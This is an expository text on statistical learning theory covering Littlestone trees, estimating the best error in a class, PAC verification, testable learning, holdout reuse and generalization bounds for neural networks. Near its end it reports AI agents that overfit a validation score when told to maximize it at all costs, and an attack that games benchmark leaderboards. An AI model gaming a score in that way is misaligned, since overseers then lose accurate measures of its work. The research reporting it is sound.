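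A Littlestone tree describes a questioner who asks for the label of one input, chooses the next input based on the answer, and so on. H has an infinite Littlestone tree if the questions can go on forever with every finite series of answers fitting some hypothesis in H. Thresholds on a continuous softness scale have such a tree, because the questioner can always ask about a point between the highest softness labeled 0 and the lowest labeled 1. Thresholds on the whole numbers do not, because a single answer of 1 leaves only finitely many possible thresholds. In a VCL tree, each round asks about one more input than the last, and every combination of answers must remain possible.

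Some classes with an infinite VC dimension have fast rates. Suppose two whole numbers describe each papaya, such as its age in days and its number of spots, and H contains every rule that never switches from "tasty" to "not tasty" when either number rises. Among the ten papayas (0, 9), (1, 8), …, (9, 0), none is at least as high as another on both numbers, so H can label them in every way. The same construction works for any number of papayas, so H has an infinite VC dimension. By the fundamental theorem, H is therefore not agnostically PAC learnable and does not have uniform convergence. But H has no infinite Littlestone tree, so the excess risk falls almost exponentially on every distribution.

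A weaker form of uniform convergence does hold for this class. Hanneke and Moran show that if a class has no infinite VCL tree, then on every distribution the fraction of the sample on which a rule outputs 1 approaches the probability that it outputs 1, for all the rules at once. The speed again depends on the distribution.

For a finite class, it is easy to see why distribution-dependent constants give no sample size in advance. Hanneke and Moran bound the expected excess risk of ERM by

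2|H|·exp(−Δ²m/2),

where Δ is the difference between the lowest true error in H and the next lowest. With a thousand rules, bringing this bound down to 0.05 takes about 8,500 examples if Δ = 0.05, and about 212,000 if Δ = 0.01. Since Δ depends on D, the newcomer cannot tell which number applies.

A fast rate for the excess risk also doesn't let us estimate true error any faster. Even when ERM has found the best of the thousand rules, that rule's training error is an average of m random losses. If its true error is 0.3, its training error on 10,000 papayas typically differs from that by about 0.005.

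A user with a finite class can rely on Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, which hold for every distribution. No such guarantee exists for a class with infinite VC dimension. Suppose the newcomer uses the rules based on age and spots and has collected a million papayas. By the no-free-lunch theorem, every learner has some distribution on which that sample is too small, even though some rule in H never errs. With the learner of Hanneke and Moran, the excess risk on that distribution will eventually fall almost exponentially, but the newcomer can't use their theorem to determine whether a million papayas are enough.

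## Can the error of the best hypothesis in the class be estimated?

An agnostic guarantee limits a model's true error to L* + ε, so an upper bound on L* would give a numerical bound on the true error. Subtracting a lower bound on L* from a model's measured true error gives a limit on its excess risk, which shows whether H might contain a much better hypothesis.

### The lowest training error

The obvious estimate of L* is the lowest training error in H. If the sample is ε-representative, meaning that every hypothesis in H has a training error within ε of its true error, this estimate is off by at most ε.

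1. Let h_S be the hypothesis with the lowest training error. Its true error is at most L_S(h_S) + ε. L* cannot exceed the true error of any member of H, so L* ≤ L_S(h_S) + ε.
2. Let h* be a hypothesis whose true error is L*, or as close to L* as we like if no hypothesis attains it. Its training error is at most L* + ε, and that of h_S is no higher. So L_S(h_S) ≤ L* + ε.

With 51,000 papayas from world A, the lowest training error of any threshold is about 0.05, so L* is at most about 0.10. Any learner with an excess risk of at most 0.05 then has a true error of at most about 0.15. This bound holds even for an improper learner that memorizes the sampled papayas, although that learner's own training error carries no information about its true error.

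Step 2 needs only Hoeffding's inequality for h*, not uniform convergence. The inequality applies whatever the VC dimension of H, because h* does not depend on the sample. If every rule in a class misclassifies at least 30% of 738 papayas, then L* is at least 0.255 with 95% confidence. This lower bound is useless when H can fit the whole sample, because the lowest training error is then 0. Step 1 needs a stronger argument because it concerns a hypothesis chosen from the data.

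### Learnable problems without uniform convergence

Uniform convergence is sufficient for step 1 but not necessary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved in their Lemma 16 that the lowest training error approaches L* in every learnable problem in the general setting.

The papaya-profile problem shows that the lowest training error can be close to L* even when ERM fails. ERM returns a profile with a true error of at least 1/2, so that profile's training error is a very bad estimate of its true error. But the profile h = 0 has a loss of 0.01 on every papaya, so the lowest training error and L* both lie between 0 and 0.01.

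For the proof, let r(k) be the expected excess risk that some learner guarantees on every distribution after k examples, and let losses lie between 0 and 1.

1. Pick k of the m examples at random, allowing repeats, and train the learner on them to get a hypothesis h′. Unless an example comes up twice, which has a probability of at most k²/(2m), these are k independent draws from D. The true error of h′ is then within r(k) of L*, on average.
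2. The k examples are also independent draws from a different distribution, which picks uniformly from the m examples in the sample. Under that distribution, the true error of a hypothesis is its training error on the whole sample, and the best-in-class error is the lowest training error. The learner works on every distribution, so the training error of h′ is within r(k) of the lowest, on average.
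3. The unused examples played no part in training h′, so its average loss on them is within 1/√(m − k) of its true error, on average. Adding the k used examples to that average changes it by at most 2k/m.

The lowest training error is therefore close to the training error of h′, which is close to the true error of h′, which is close to L*. Adding up the differences, and allowing for repeats, gives

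E|L_S(h_S) − L*| ≤ 2r(k) + 2/√m + 2k²/m

for any k between 2 and m/2.

Suppose r(k) = 1/√k and the newcomer has 100 million examples. With k = 100, the bound is about 0.2, nearly all of it from the term 2r(k). The best k is about 900, which lowers the bound to about 0.083. Uniform convergence gives a much smaller margin with the same sample, about 0.0014 for thresholds by the 1971 formula of Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Even with the best k, the lemma's bound shrinks only like m^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as many examples.

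The lemma bounds an average over samples, but a bound that holds with high confidence is only slightly looser here. Replacing one example changes the lowest training error by at most 1/m, so by McDiarmid's inequality it is within about 0.00014 of its expected value with 95% confidence. The learner's expected excess risk after 100 million examples is at most 0.0001, so its excess risk is at most 0.002 with 95% confidence. Together with the lemma, these bounds imply with 90% confidence that the learner's true error is at most about 0.086 above the lowest training error.

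An agnostic learner therefore gives its user an estimate of L* without uniform convergence and without any knowledge of D beyond the independence of the examples, so the estimate is possible despite Zheng and colleagues' objection that nobody knows D. However, it is poor at ordinary sample sizes. With 10,000 examples, the best k gives a bound of about 0.54 on the distance between the lowest training error and L*.

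Finding the lowest training error can also take too long. For an upper bound on L*, the user can substitute the training error of any hypothesis in H, since the lowest is no higher. The further that error is above the lowest, the looser the bound. For a lower bound on L*, the user has to know that no hypothesis in H has a training error below the value used.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define a learner as a rule that returns a member of H, so the lemma does not cover problems that only improper learners can solve. Step 2 also requires a learner that works on every distribution, including the artificial one that the sample defines, which excludes learners that work only for Gaussian inputs or whose rate depends on D.

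### Estimating L* with too little data to learn

When a class can fit every label in the sample, its lowest training error is 0 whether L* is large or small. Other statistics from the sample can still be used to estimate L*. *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (Kong and Valiant, 2018) shows how to estimate the error of the best linear rule under squared loss from fewer examples than are needed to find that rule.

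If the labels are scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, L* is the fraction of their variance that the best linear rule leaves unexplained. Suppose the d features have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with one another, and let β be the weights of the best linear rule. For two independent examples, the product y₁y₂(x₁·x₂) has expected value ‖β‖², which is the fraction of the variance that the best rule explains. The estimator averages this product over all pairs of examples and subtracts the result from the average of y².

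Because n examples form about n²/2 pairs, the average stabilizes with relatively few examples. If the features and labels also have bounded fourth moments, which excludes very heavy tails, a number of examples proportional to √d is enough for any fixed accuracy, while finding β takes a number proportional to d. This result is agnostic because the labels can depend on the features in any way.

With 10,000 features and 3,000 examples, a linear rule can fit the labels exactly, so the lowest training error is 0. But if the labels are coin flips of +1 and −1, the true error of the best linear rule, L*, is 1, and the estimate is centered on 1 with a standard deviation of only about 0.05.

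Kong and Valiant also tested their estimators on 150,000 wine reviews, where the task was to predict each wine's score from its tasting notes. A linear rule using products of word vectors explained about 53% of the variance in the scores. They report consistently accurate estimates on their data, including when there were fewer examples than features. They propose using the estimators on a small free portion of a dataset to check whether the full dataset is worth buying.

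The method depends on knowing the correlations between features. Estimating them from unlabeled data takes at least order d examples, so the method reduces only the number of labels needed. If the correlations are unknown and the labels are a linear function plus independent noise, about d^(1−√ε) examples give an error of order ε. With ε = 0.01 that is d^0.9, which saves little. With no limits on the correlations or on the size of β, no method can distinguish noiseless labels from pure noise with fewer than order d examples.

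Estimating the best error is harder for classification. Kong and Valiant estimate the error of the best halfspace only when the inputs are Gaussian and the labels follow a logistic model, in which the probability of a positive label rises smoothly with a weighted sum of the features. Under these assumptions, they can calculate the error from the length of the weight vector β, so they need to estimate only that length. They point out that, for arbitrary inputs and labels, known hardness results for halfspaces rule out an efficient method as general as the one for squared loss.

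The saving in data also disappears when the inputs can have any distribution. In *Distribution-Free Halfspace Testing with Samples*, Chen, Ferreira Pinto Jr. and colleagues (2026) studied the easier task of telling L* = 0 from L* > ε for halfspaces on n features. They proved that it takes order (n + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, the same as learning a halfspace in the realizable case. A tester that declares L* = 0 if some halfspace fits the whole sample needs the fewest examples possible, up to a constant factor.

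The lower bound uses a construction that came out of conversations with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Each input contains a random string and a number that combines the string, a secret list of weights and one hidden bit. In one version the hidden bit is the label, and a halfspace with the secret weights can recover it, so L* = 0. In the other version the label is an independent coin flip, so L* = 0.5. With far fewer than n examples, the two versions produce practically the same samples.

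For some simpler classes, a user can estimate L* from many unlabeled inputs and few labels. *Active Tolerant Testing* (Blum and Hu, 2017) gives a method for rules that output 1 on a union of d intervals. The method chooses which inputs to label from a pool of order (d/ε²)·ln(1/ε) unlabeled inputs. The number of labels depends on ε but not on d.

### Proofs that a hypothesis is nearly the best

A company with more data than its client might train a model and claim that no hypothesis in H does much better. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, asked how many examples the client needs to check such a claim. In their model of PAC verification, a verifier exchanges messages with an untrusted prover. If the prover is honest, the verifier very probably outputs a hypothesis with a small excess risk. If the prover cheats, the verifier very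 probably either rejects or still outputs such a hypothesis.

In the realizable case L* is 0, so the verifier only has to estimate the proposed model's error on fresh examples. In the agnostic case, Goldwasser and colleagues explain, a model that errs 15% of the time could be excellent or very poor compared with the rest of H. The verifier therefore needs a lower bound on L*, and the prover can supply evidence for one.

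For thresholds, the evidence is two groups of papayas. Group A has softness below a and label 1, and group B has softness at least b and label 0, where a ≤ b. A threshold at or above a mislabels all of group A, and a threshold below a mislabels all of group B. So if each group has probability ℓ, then L* ≥ ℓ. The verifier can check both probabilities to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, using 877 papayas.

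In world B, taking a = b = 0.5 gives two groups of probability 0.25 each, so L* is at least 0.25. The threshold at 0.5 errs on exactly these two groups, so L* is at most 0.50. The true value is 0.45. In general, this kind of evidence determines L* only to within a factor of two, so Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee a true error of at most 2L* + ε.

The method extends to rules that place d thresholds side by side, where the prover sends d pairs of groups. The verifier tests whether the errors as a whole are distributed over the groups as the prover described. This takes about √d examples, fewer than checking every group separately would. Without a prover, even telling a low L* from a high one takes about d examples for this class.

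Later work removed the factor of two for unions of intervals. The table gives sample sizes for a fixed δ, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Class | Examples to learn | Examples to verify | Guarantee on the true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| d thresholds side by side (Goldwasser and colleagues) | d | √d | 2L* + ε |
| Unions of d intervals (Mutreja and Shafer) | d/ε² | √d/ε^2.5 | L* + ε |
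| Unions of d intervals (Bun and colleagues) | d/ε² | √d/ε² | L* + ε |
| A random collection of rules that each answer 1 on half the inputs (Goldwasser and colleagues) | d | d | L* + ε |

Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, also proved that a verifier needs at least order √d/ε² examples for every class of VC dimension d. Take d inputs that H can label in every way. The verifier has to distinguish coin-flip labels, for which L* = 1/2, from slightly biased labels, for which L* = 1/2 − ε, and this takes order √d/ε² examples. With d = 10,000, a prover can therefore reduce the number of examples the verifier needs by a factor of at most about 100, ignoring constants.

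*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto Jr., 2026) gives a protocol that lets the verifier estimate L* itself. The prover sends a hypothesis and a complete description of a distribution D′, which should be D. The verifier uses its examples to test whether every hypothesis in H has nearly the same error under D′ as under D. If so, the verifier can compute the lowest error in H under D′ without more data, and the result is close to L*.

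Other protocols certify only that the excess risk is small, but a verifier who also estimates the accepted model's true error from fresh examples can estimate L*. If the model belongs to H and has an error of 0.15 and an excess risk of at most 0.05, then L* lies between 0.10 and 0.15.

A prover can also save the verifier computing time instead of data. In a protocol from *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), the verifier draws a full sample of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² and sends it to the prover. The prover returns a hypothesis and proves interactively that its training error is nearly minimal. By uniform convergence, that training error is close to L*, so the verifier can estimate L* without searching H.

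Practical learning algorithms often have no agnostic guarantee, so Mutreja and Shafer also defined a version of verification that compares a model's error with the expected error of a particular algorithm instead of L*.

### Testable learning

Fast agnostic learners for halfspaces and other classes usually assume that the inputs follow a particular distribution, such as a Gaussian. If the assumption is false, the excess risk may be large, and measuring the model's error does not reveal this. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) gives the example of a learner with ε = 0.01 whose output errs 25% of the time on fresh data. This could happen because the assumption holds and every hypothesis in H errs at least 24% of the time, or because the assumption fails and the learner missed a nearly perfect hypothesis in H.

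No finite sample can establish that inputs are Gaussian, because a distribution that picks uniformly from an enormous list of Gaussian draws would produce practically the same samples. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan therefore pair the learner with a tester that must usually accept when the assumption holds. Whenever the tester is reasonably likely to accept, the learner must achieve a small excess risk, even if the assumption is false.

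For halfspaces, their tester computes averages of products of the input's coordinates and compares them with the Gaussian values. If these match closely enough, each halfspace has a polynomial that approximates it well on the actual inputs, and the learner uses regression to find a polynomial that predicts nearly as well as the best halfspace. The running time is n^Õ(1/ε⁴), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari, 2022) reduced it to n^Õ(1/ε²), which matches the best learners that assume Gaussian inputs without testing for them. With ε = 0.1, the exponent is still around 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

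Testing can take far more time than learning. One example is the class of rules that output 1 inside some convex region. For Gaussian inputs in n dimensions, a known algorithm learns this class agnostically in time n^Õ(√n/ε⁴), but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that any tester-learner pair needs time exponential in n.

For the same class, the lowest training error can fail as an estimate of L* when a learner works only on one distribution. In high dimensions, nearly all the points in a Gaussian sample lie outside the convex hull of the others, so a convex region can pick out almost any subset of them. If the labels are coin flips, the lowest training error is therefore close to 0, although L* is 0.5.

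Gollakota and colleagues proved that a class is testably learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds on the assumed distribution, and that the class's Rademacher complexity determines the number of examples needed. So when a testable learner exists and its assumption holds, the lowest training error in the class also approaches L* as the sample grows, and it can serve as an estimate of L* if someone can compute it. Ordinary learning on a single distribution does not require uniform convergence.

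When a testable learner accepts, it certifies that its model's error is at most L* + ε, without estimating L*. If the model errs 25% of the time and ε = 0.01, then L* is at least 0.24. But L* could be much higher, because most testable learners use polynomial regression and are improper, so their models can lie outside H and beat every hypothesis in it. Bun and colleagues obtain proper testable learners for halfspaces and decision trees by letting the learner request labels for inputs of its choice. From random examples alone, their proper learners guarantee only an error of at most 3L* + ε.

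*Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) extends the method to labels that come from a halfspace but are each flipped with a probability that can vary with the input and stays below some limit under 1/2. Earlier results for this kind of noise covered only halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. If the noise assumption is true, the limit on the flipping probability is already an upper bound on L*.

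*Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) gives a testable learner with a weaker guarantee for classes such as intersections of halfspaces. For example, if L* is at most 0.4, any model the learner outputs errs at most about 47.9% of the time. The user doesn't know whether L* is that low, but if the model errs more often than that on enough fresh data, L* is very probably above 0.4.

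## Can a held-out test set replace uniform convergence?

Zheng and colleagues used uniform convergence because an agnostic guarantee doesn't give a number for a trained model's error. A simpler way to estimate that error is to set aside some labeled examples and count the model's mistakes on them. This works better than uniform convergence for a single finished model, but people who use the same examples to choose among models need a small version of uniform convergence again.

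### One finished model

A test set is a sample from D that plays no part in training or choosing the model, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. With 10,000 test examples, the error rate on the test set is within 1.4 percentage points of the true error with 95% confidence, regardless of H or the learner.

Test sets can therefore give accurate error estimates in cases where uniform convergence fails. In the papaya-profile problem, a profile can have a training error of 0 and a true error of 1/2, but its average loss on 738 fresh papayas would very probably lie between 0.45 and 0.55. The altered thresholds from world A, which had a training error of 0 or 1, would both have a test error near 0.05.

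Hoeffding's inequality also gives a looser bound than necessary. As Langford (2005) explains in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, the number of mistakes a fixed classifier makes on m test examples follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin. The upper limit on the true error is the largest error rate at which the probability of making that many mistakes or fewer is still at least δ. For 38 mistakes in 100 examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 90% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.50, while the exact binomial calculation gives 0.30 to 0.47.

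The exact calculation helps most when errors are rare. With confidence 1 − δ, a model that makes no mistakes on m examples has a true error of at most ln(1/δ)/m. For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence that is 0.03%, while the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives 1.2%. Langford also warns against the common shortcut of treating the error rate as normally distributed and using an interval of two standard deviations on either side. If the model makes no mistakes, the estimated standard deviation is 0, so the interval has no width even after only ten examples.

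### Choosing among models on the same test set

Suppose the newcomer trains 1,000 models, tests them all on the same 10,000 examples, and reports the one with the fewest mistakes. The choice of model now depends on the test set, so the margin of 1.4 points no longer applies. But the 1,000 models were fixed before the test, so they form a finite class, and the union bound gives a wider margin that holds for all of them at once.

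| Models compared on 10,000 test examples | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 points |

A held-out test set gives uniform convergence over the list of trained models instead of over H. Each model may come from a class with infinite VC dimension, because only the length of the list matters.

A second held-out sample brings the margin back to 1.4 points. The newcomer chooses the winner on one sample, called the validation set, and then measures the winner's error once on the other. Choosing the winner is ERM over the list, so with 10,000 validation examples we can be 95% confident that the winner's true error is at most 4.6 points above that of the best model on the list.

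### When test scores shape the next model

The union bound requires a list of models that doesn't depend on the test set. People often break this condition by looking at a test score, changing the model and testing again on the same examples.

A simple attack shows how misleading a test set can become when it is used to build the model. Suppose we test a thousand coin-flip rules, each with a true error of 50%, on 10,000 examples, reverse every rule that is right on less than half of them, and take a majority vote. After the reversals, the rules beat 50% on the test set by about 0.4 points on average, purely by chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. It is right on about 60% of the test set but only 50% of fresh examples.

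The original 1,000 rules all stay within the 2.3-point margin, but the vote falls outside it because the test scores were used to choose it from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible votes. A union bound over all those votes gives a valid margin of about 19 points.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed the same effect in a procedure that analysts might use in practice. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. The analyst kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both samples and then combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier was over 63% accurate on the held-out examples, though no classifier could beat 50% on new examples.

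Uniform convergence has an advantage here because it covers a whole class at once. As Dwork and colleagues point out, it therefore still holds when the analyst chooses hypotheses from that class adaptively. With enough papayas, the newcomer can keep adjusting the threshold in response to the last score without being misled.

Without a limit on the class, adaptive reuse requires a much larger test set in the worst case. According to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026), the test set must grow like log k to estimate k quantities fixed in advance, but like √k if the quantities are chosen adaptively. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to limit what the analyst learns from each test.

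Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. If a model's scores on the training and held-out data are close, the analyst sees only the training score. Otherwise the analyst sees the held-out score with random noise added, which uses up one of a limited number of such answers. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting to the held-out data.

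In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a leaderboard that compares each submission with the best so far and changes its published score only after a clear improvement. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) use a stricter version that reports only whether each submission beats the best so far. With 50 submissions, there are at most about 14 million possible sequences of reports up to the seventh improvement. For fixed training data, the reports determine the model, so at most about 14 million models are possible. A union bound over them gives a margin of 4.7 points on 5,000 validation examples, against 2.4 points for the first model submitted. This is again uniform convergence over a finite class, now made up of every model the analyst might have reached.

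### How much overfitting reuse causes in practice

Evidence from ordinary use suggests that overfitting to test sets is milder than the worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) studied 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part, whose scores contestants see during the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. A large difference between a submission's scores on the two parts would suggest overfitting to the public part.

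Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting from test set reuse, even in a competition with 35,000 submissions. Among the top submissions, the effect was usually under one percentage point. Of the five accuracy competitions with the largest differences, four had very small test sets or data from very few people, and the one with the largest difference had public and private test data that followed different distributions. They suggested using at least about 10,000 test examples.

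In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (October 2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert measured how tuning on the test set affects scores. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, with eight model designs for each. In each run they tried 30 random settings of hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, and picked the best setting on either a validation set or the test set. Picking on the test set inflated the average score for all 40 combinations of benchmark and design.

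| Benchmark | Inflation of test accuracy, in points | Change in the ranking of the eight designs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 0.72 to 1.56 | None |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.08 to 0.18 | None |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 1.26 to 2.81 | None |
| MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases) | 0.99 to 1.58 | One neighboring pair swapped |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 0.20 to 0.85 | One neighboring pair swapped |

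In 35 of the 40 cases, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The ranking held because all the designs gained by about the same amount. When the comparison was unfair because only one design used the test set, that design overtook at least one rival in 18 of the 40 cases. For hyperparameter search on a validation set, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports no harmful overfitting in about 60% of runs.

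These results are limited in two ways. Fregonara and colleagues chose settings at random, so no score influenced the next attempt, and honest researchers don't behave like the attacker who combines coin-flip rules. Bertran and colleagues tested whether ordinary research strategies are simple enough to explain this difference. They let AI agents search for good models with a validation set, compressed each winning strategy into a prompt of 32 tokens (short pieces of text), and gave it to a new agent that had only the training data. The new agents largely matched the original performance, so little of it can have come from quirks of the validation examples.

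The same agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data. The advantage disappeared when new agents tried to reproduce it from short prompts.

Benchmarks for language models often report many scores at once, which adds a further risk. Allouah and Duchi studied leaderboards where users can weight several criteria as they like. For a fixed number of criteria, a test set whose size grows like log k is still enough to track the best of k adaptive submissions. But once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k, the required size grows like √k, because many more submissions can be the best under some weighting.

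They also attacked four real benchmarks by submitting programs that send each question to one of two language models chosen at random. When the attacker got feedback only on submissions that set a new record for a single overall score, it falsely ranked first in 49% of trials on average. When it got feedback on every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks, the figure was 95%. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem.

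### The cost of holding data out

Examples held out for testing cannot be used for training. Since the worst-case excess risk shrinks like √(d/m), holding out a fifth of a large dataset raises that limit by only about 12%. The trade-off is much worse with little data. If a newcomer with 100 papayas holds out 20, only 80 are left for training, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 30 percentage points on the test score. The newcomer could then retrain on all 100, but the test score would have been measured on the earlier model.

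Cross-validation uses every papaya for both training and testing. In the ten-fold version, the newcomer divides the papayas into ten groups, trains ten models that each leave out one group, tests each model on the group it left out, and averages the ten error rates. However, the average describes ten models trained on 90% of the data, and none of them is the model the newcomer would finally use. The training sets also overlap, so the test results are not independent and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to the average.

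In 2005, Langford knew of only weak general results for some forms of cross-validation. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, still describe what cross-validation estimates as an active research area. Cross-validation doesn't solve the problem of reusing data either. Dwork and colleagues note that it would have overfitted in their experiment too, because the analyst would again have used the same data to choose the features and to judge the final classifier.

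A test score also doesn't show why a model has the error it does. If a threshold has a test error of 0.45, the labels may be very noisy, or the class may be too simple, as in world B. Unlike the sample-size formulas, a test set doesn't help the newcomer decide in advance how many papayas to buy.

### Judging a model and judging an algorithm

Luo and Barber show that a test set makes it easy to estimate the error of a particular model, which is what a company needs to know if it wants to use that model. But a test set hardly helps a researcher who proposes a new training method and needs to know how well it does on average over training sets.

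Suppose an algorithm returns a perfect model on 80% of training sets of size n and an always-wrong model on the other 20%, so its expected error is 0.20. Someone who runs it once has an 80% chance of getting a perfect model. Even a million test examples would then not reveal that the algorithm fails on other training sets, because they all test the same model.

Luo and Barber prove a general limit for tests that may run the algorithm as often as they like but cannot analyze how it works. The test should certify that the algorithm's expected error is below some value τ, and it must wrongly certify a worse algorithm with probability at most α, whatever the algorithm and the distribution. If R is the algorithm's expected error and N is the total number of examples, then the probability that the test certifies it is at most about

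α·(1 + (τ − R)/(1 − τ))^(N/n),

provided that the inputs are infinite in number and that some function is always wrong. Take τ = 0.10 and α = 0.05, and an algorithm that never errs. With ten times as many examples as one training run uses, the chance of certifying it is at most 14%. Near-certainty takes about 28 times as many.

A simple test comes close to this limit. It divides the data into batches of n + 1 examples, trains the algorithm on n and tests it on the last one. An algorithm with an expected error of 0.10 gets 29 batches in a row right with probability 0.9²⁹, which is just under 0.05. So 29 correct answers in a row are enough to certify, at the 5% level, that the algorithm's expected error is below 0.10, and cleverer ways of reusing the data can hardly improve on this.

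Assuming that the algorithm is stable helps only if it is so stable that nearly every training set gives a model with the same error, in which case evaluating one model is as good as evaluating the algorithm. An agnostic PAC guarantee is also a statement about an algorithm, and it covers every distribution. The limit does not apply to it because its proof relies on how the learner works, which experiments of this kind cannot use.

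### Test data that don't match future data

Langford calls independent sampling from D the only unverifiable assumption behind these bounds. Uniform convergence requires it of the training data, while the test-set bound requires it only of the test data. Image classifiers, for example, often train on artificially altered pictures, which do not come from D. A bound based on those pictures would not apply, but a test-set bound based on ordinary pictures from D still would.

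Zheng and colleagues argue that the assumption itself fails for most real tasks, because training data cover the possible inputs poorly and examples are often correlated in time or space. This objection applies to agnostic guarantees, uniform convergence and test sets alike, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another. They also object that bounds based on the assumption ignore the task and so give little practical guidance. A test set avoids that criticism because it measures error on the task.

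The best-known evidence of a mismatch comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for it by imitating the original collection process. Fregonara and colleagues recount that accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, largely because the distribution had shifted and not because researchers had reused the old test set. Sampling error with 10,000 examples is only 1.4 points, so a confidence interval would not lead anyone to expect such a drop. The ranking of the models stayed nearly the same.

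Test examples can also leak into the training data. Allouah and Duchi distinguish this contamination from adaptive reuse, which can cause overfitting even when the test examples stay hidden. A recent case is SWE-bench Verified, which asks AI models to fix problems in real software. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automated tests that OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions. Leaked problems can make a model's score too high, and faulty tests can make it too low. Adding more problems of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval without correcting either error.

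## Do training-data bounds give useful numbers for neural networks?

A bound computed from the training data needs no held-out examples, but for neural networks the simplest such bound is far too large to be useful.

A neural network computes its predictions from adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Suppose a network has a million of them and stores each in 32 bits. At most 2^32,000,000 different networks of this design exist, so they form a finite class. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, with 95% confidence, the true error of every one of them exceeds its training error by at most

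√((32,000,000·ln 2 + ln 20) / (2m)).

For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with m = 60,000 training examples, this comes to 13.6, which is vacuous. Lowering it to 0.05 would take about 4.4 billion examples. Bounds based on the VC dimension do no better. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) note in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that a network's VC dimension is usually at least its number of parameters. On MNIST, a first layer of only 72 units is enough to make such a bound vacuous.

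### Networks that fit random labels

The calculation counts every network in the class, but training may reach only a small and simple part of it. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image classifiers with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which lowers the loss by making many small changes to the weights. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings.

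| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception network, CIFAR-10 (50,000 training photographs, 10 categories) | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Same | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet (1.28 million training photographs, 1,000 categories) | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Same | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Training took only a small constant factor longer on random labels than on the true labels. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

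These results make several standard bounds useless for such networks. If some network in a class fits random labels perfectly, the Rademacher bound for that class exceeds 1. Uniform stability is a strict form of stability that limits the effect of replacing one example, whatever the data are, so it does not depend on the labels. Any bound derived from it must therefore be the same for true and random labels. With random labels on CIFAR-10 the gap is 0.9, so the bound must be at least 0.9 for true labels too.

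Regularization, meaning any addition to training that discourages overfitting, does not explain the results either. Randomly cropping the images and penalizing large weights raised the small Inception network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from about 86% to 89%. Most of the networks could still fit random labels with a weight penalty, although AlexNet failed to.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2m + n weights can produce any labels on any m distinct inputs of n numbers each. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, each cropped to 2,352 numbers, that is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has.

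*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random-label experiment rules out a simple effective class. If training could return only members of a simple class, training error would be close to true error. True error on random labels is necessarily high, so training error would have been high too, but it was not.

Training might still return a much smaller set of networks when the labels are real, and a uniform bound over that set alone might be small. After 2017 many researchers looked for bounds of this kind, usually by showing that training on real data produces weights that are small in some sense.

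### Bounds that grow as data are added

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) examined these bounds in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on different numbers of MNIST examples, stopping each run once the network classified 99% of the training examples correctly by a fixed margin. The test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training examples.

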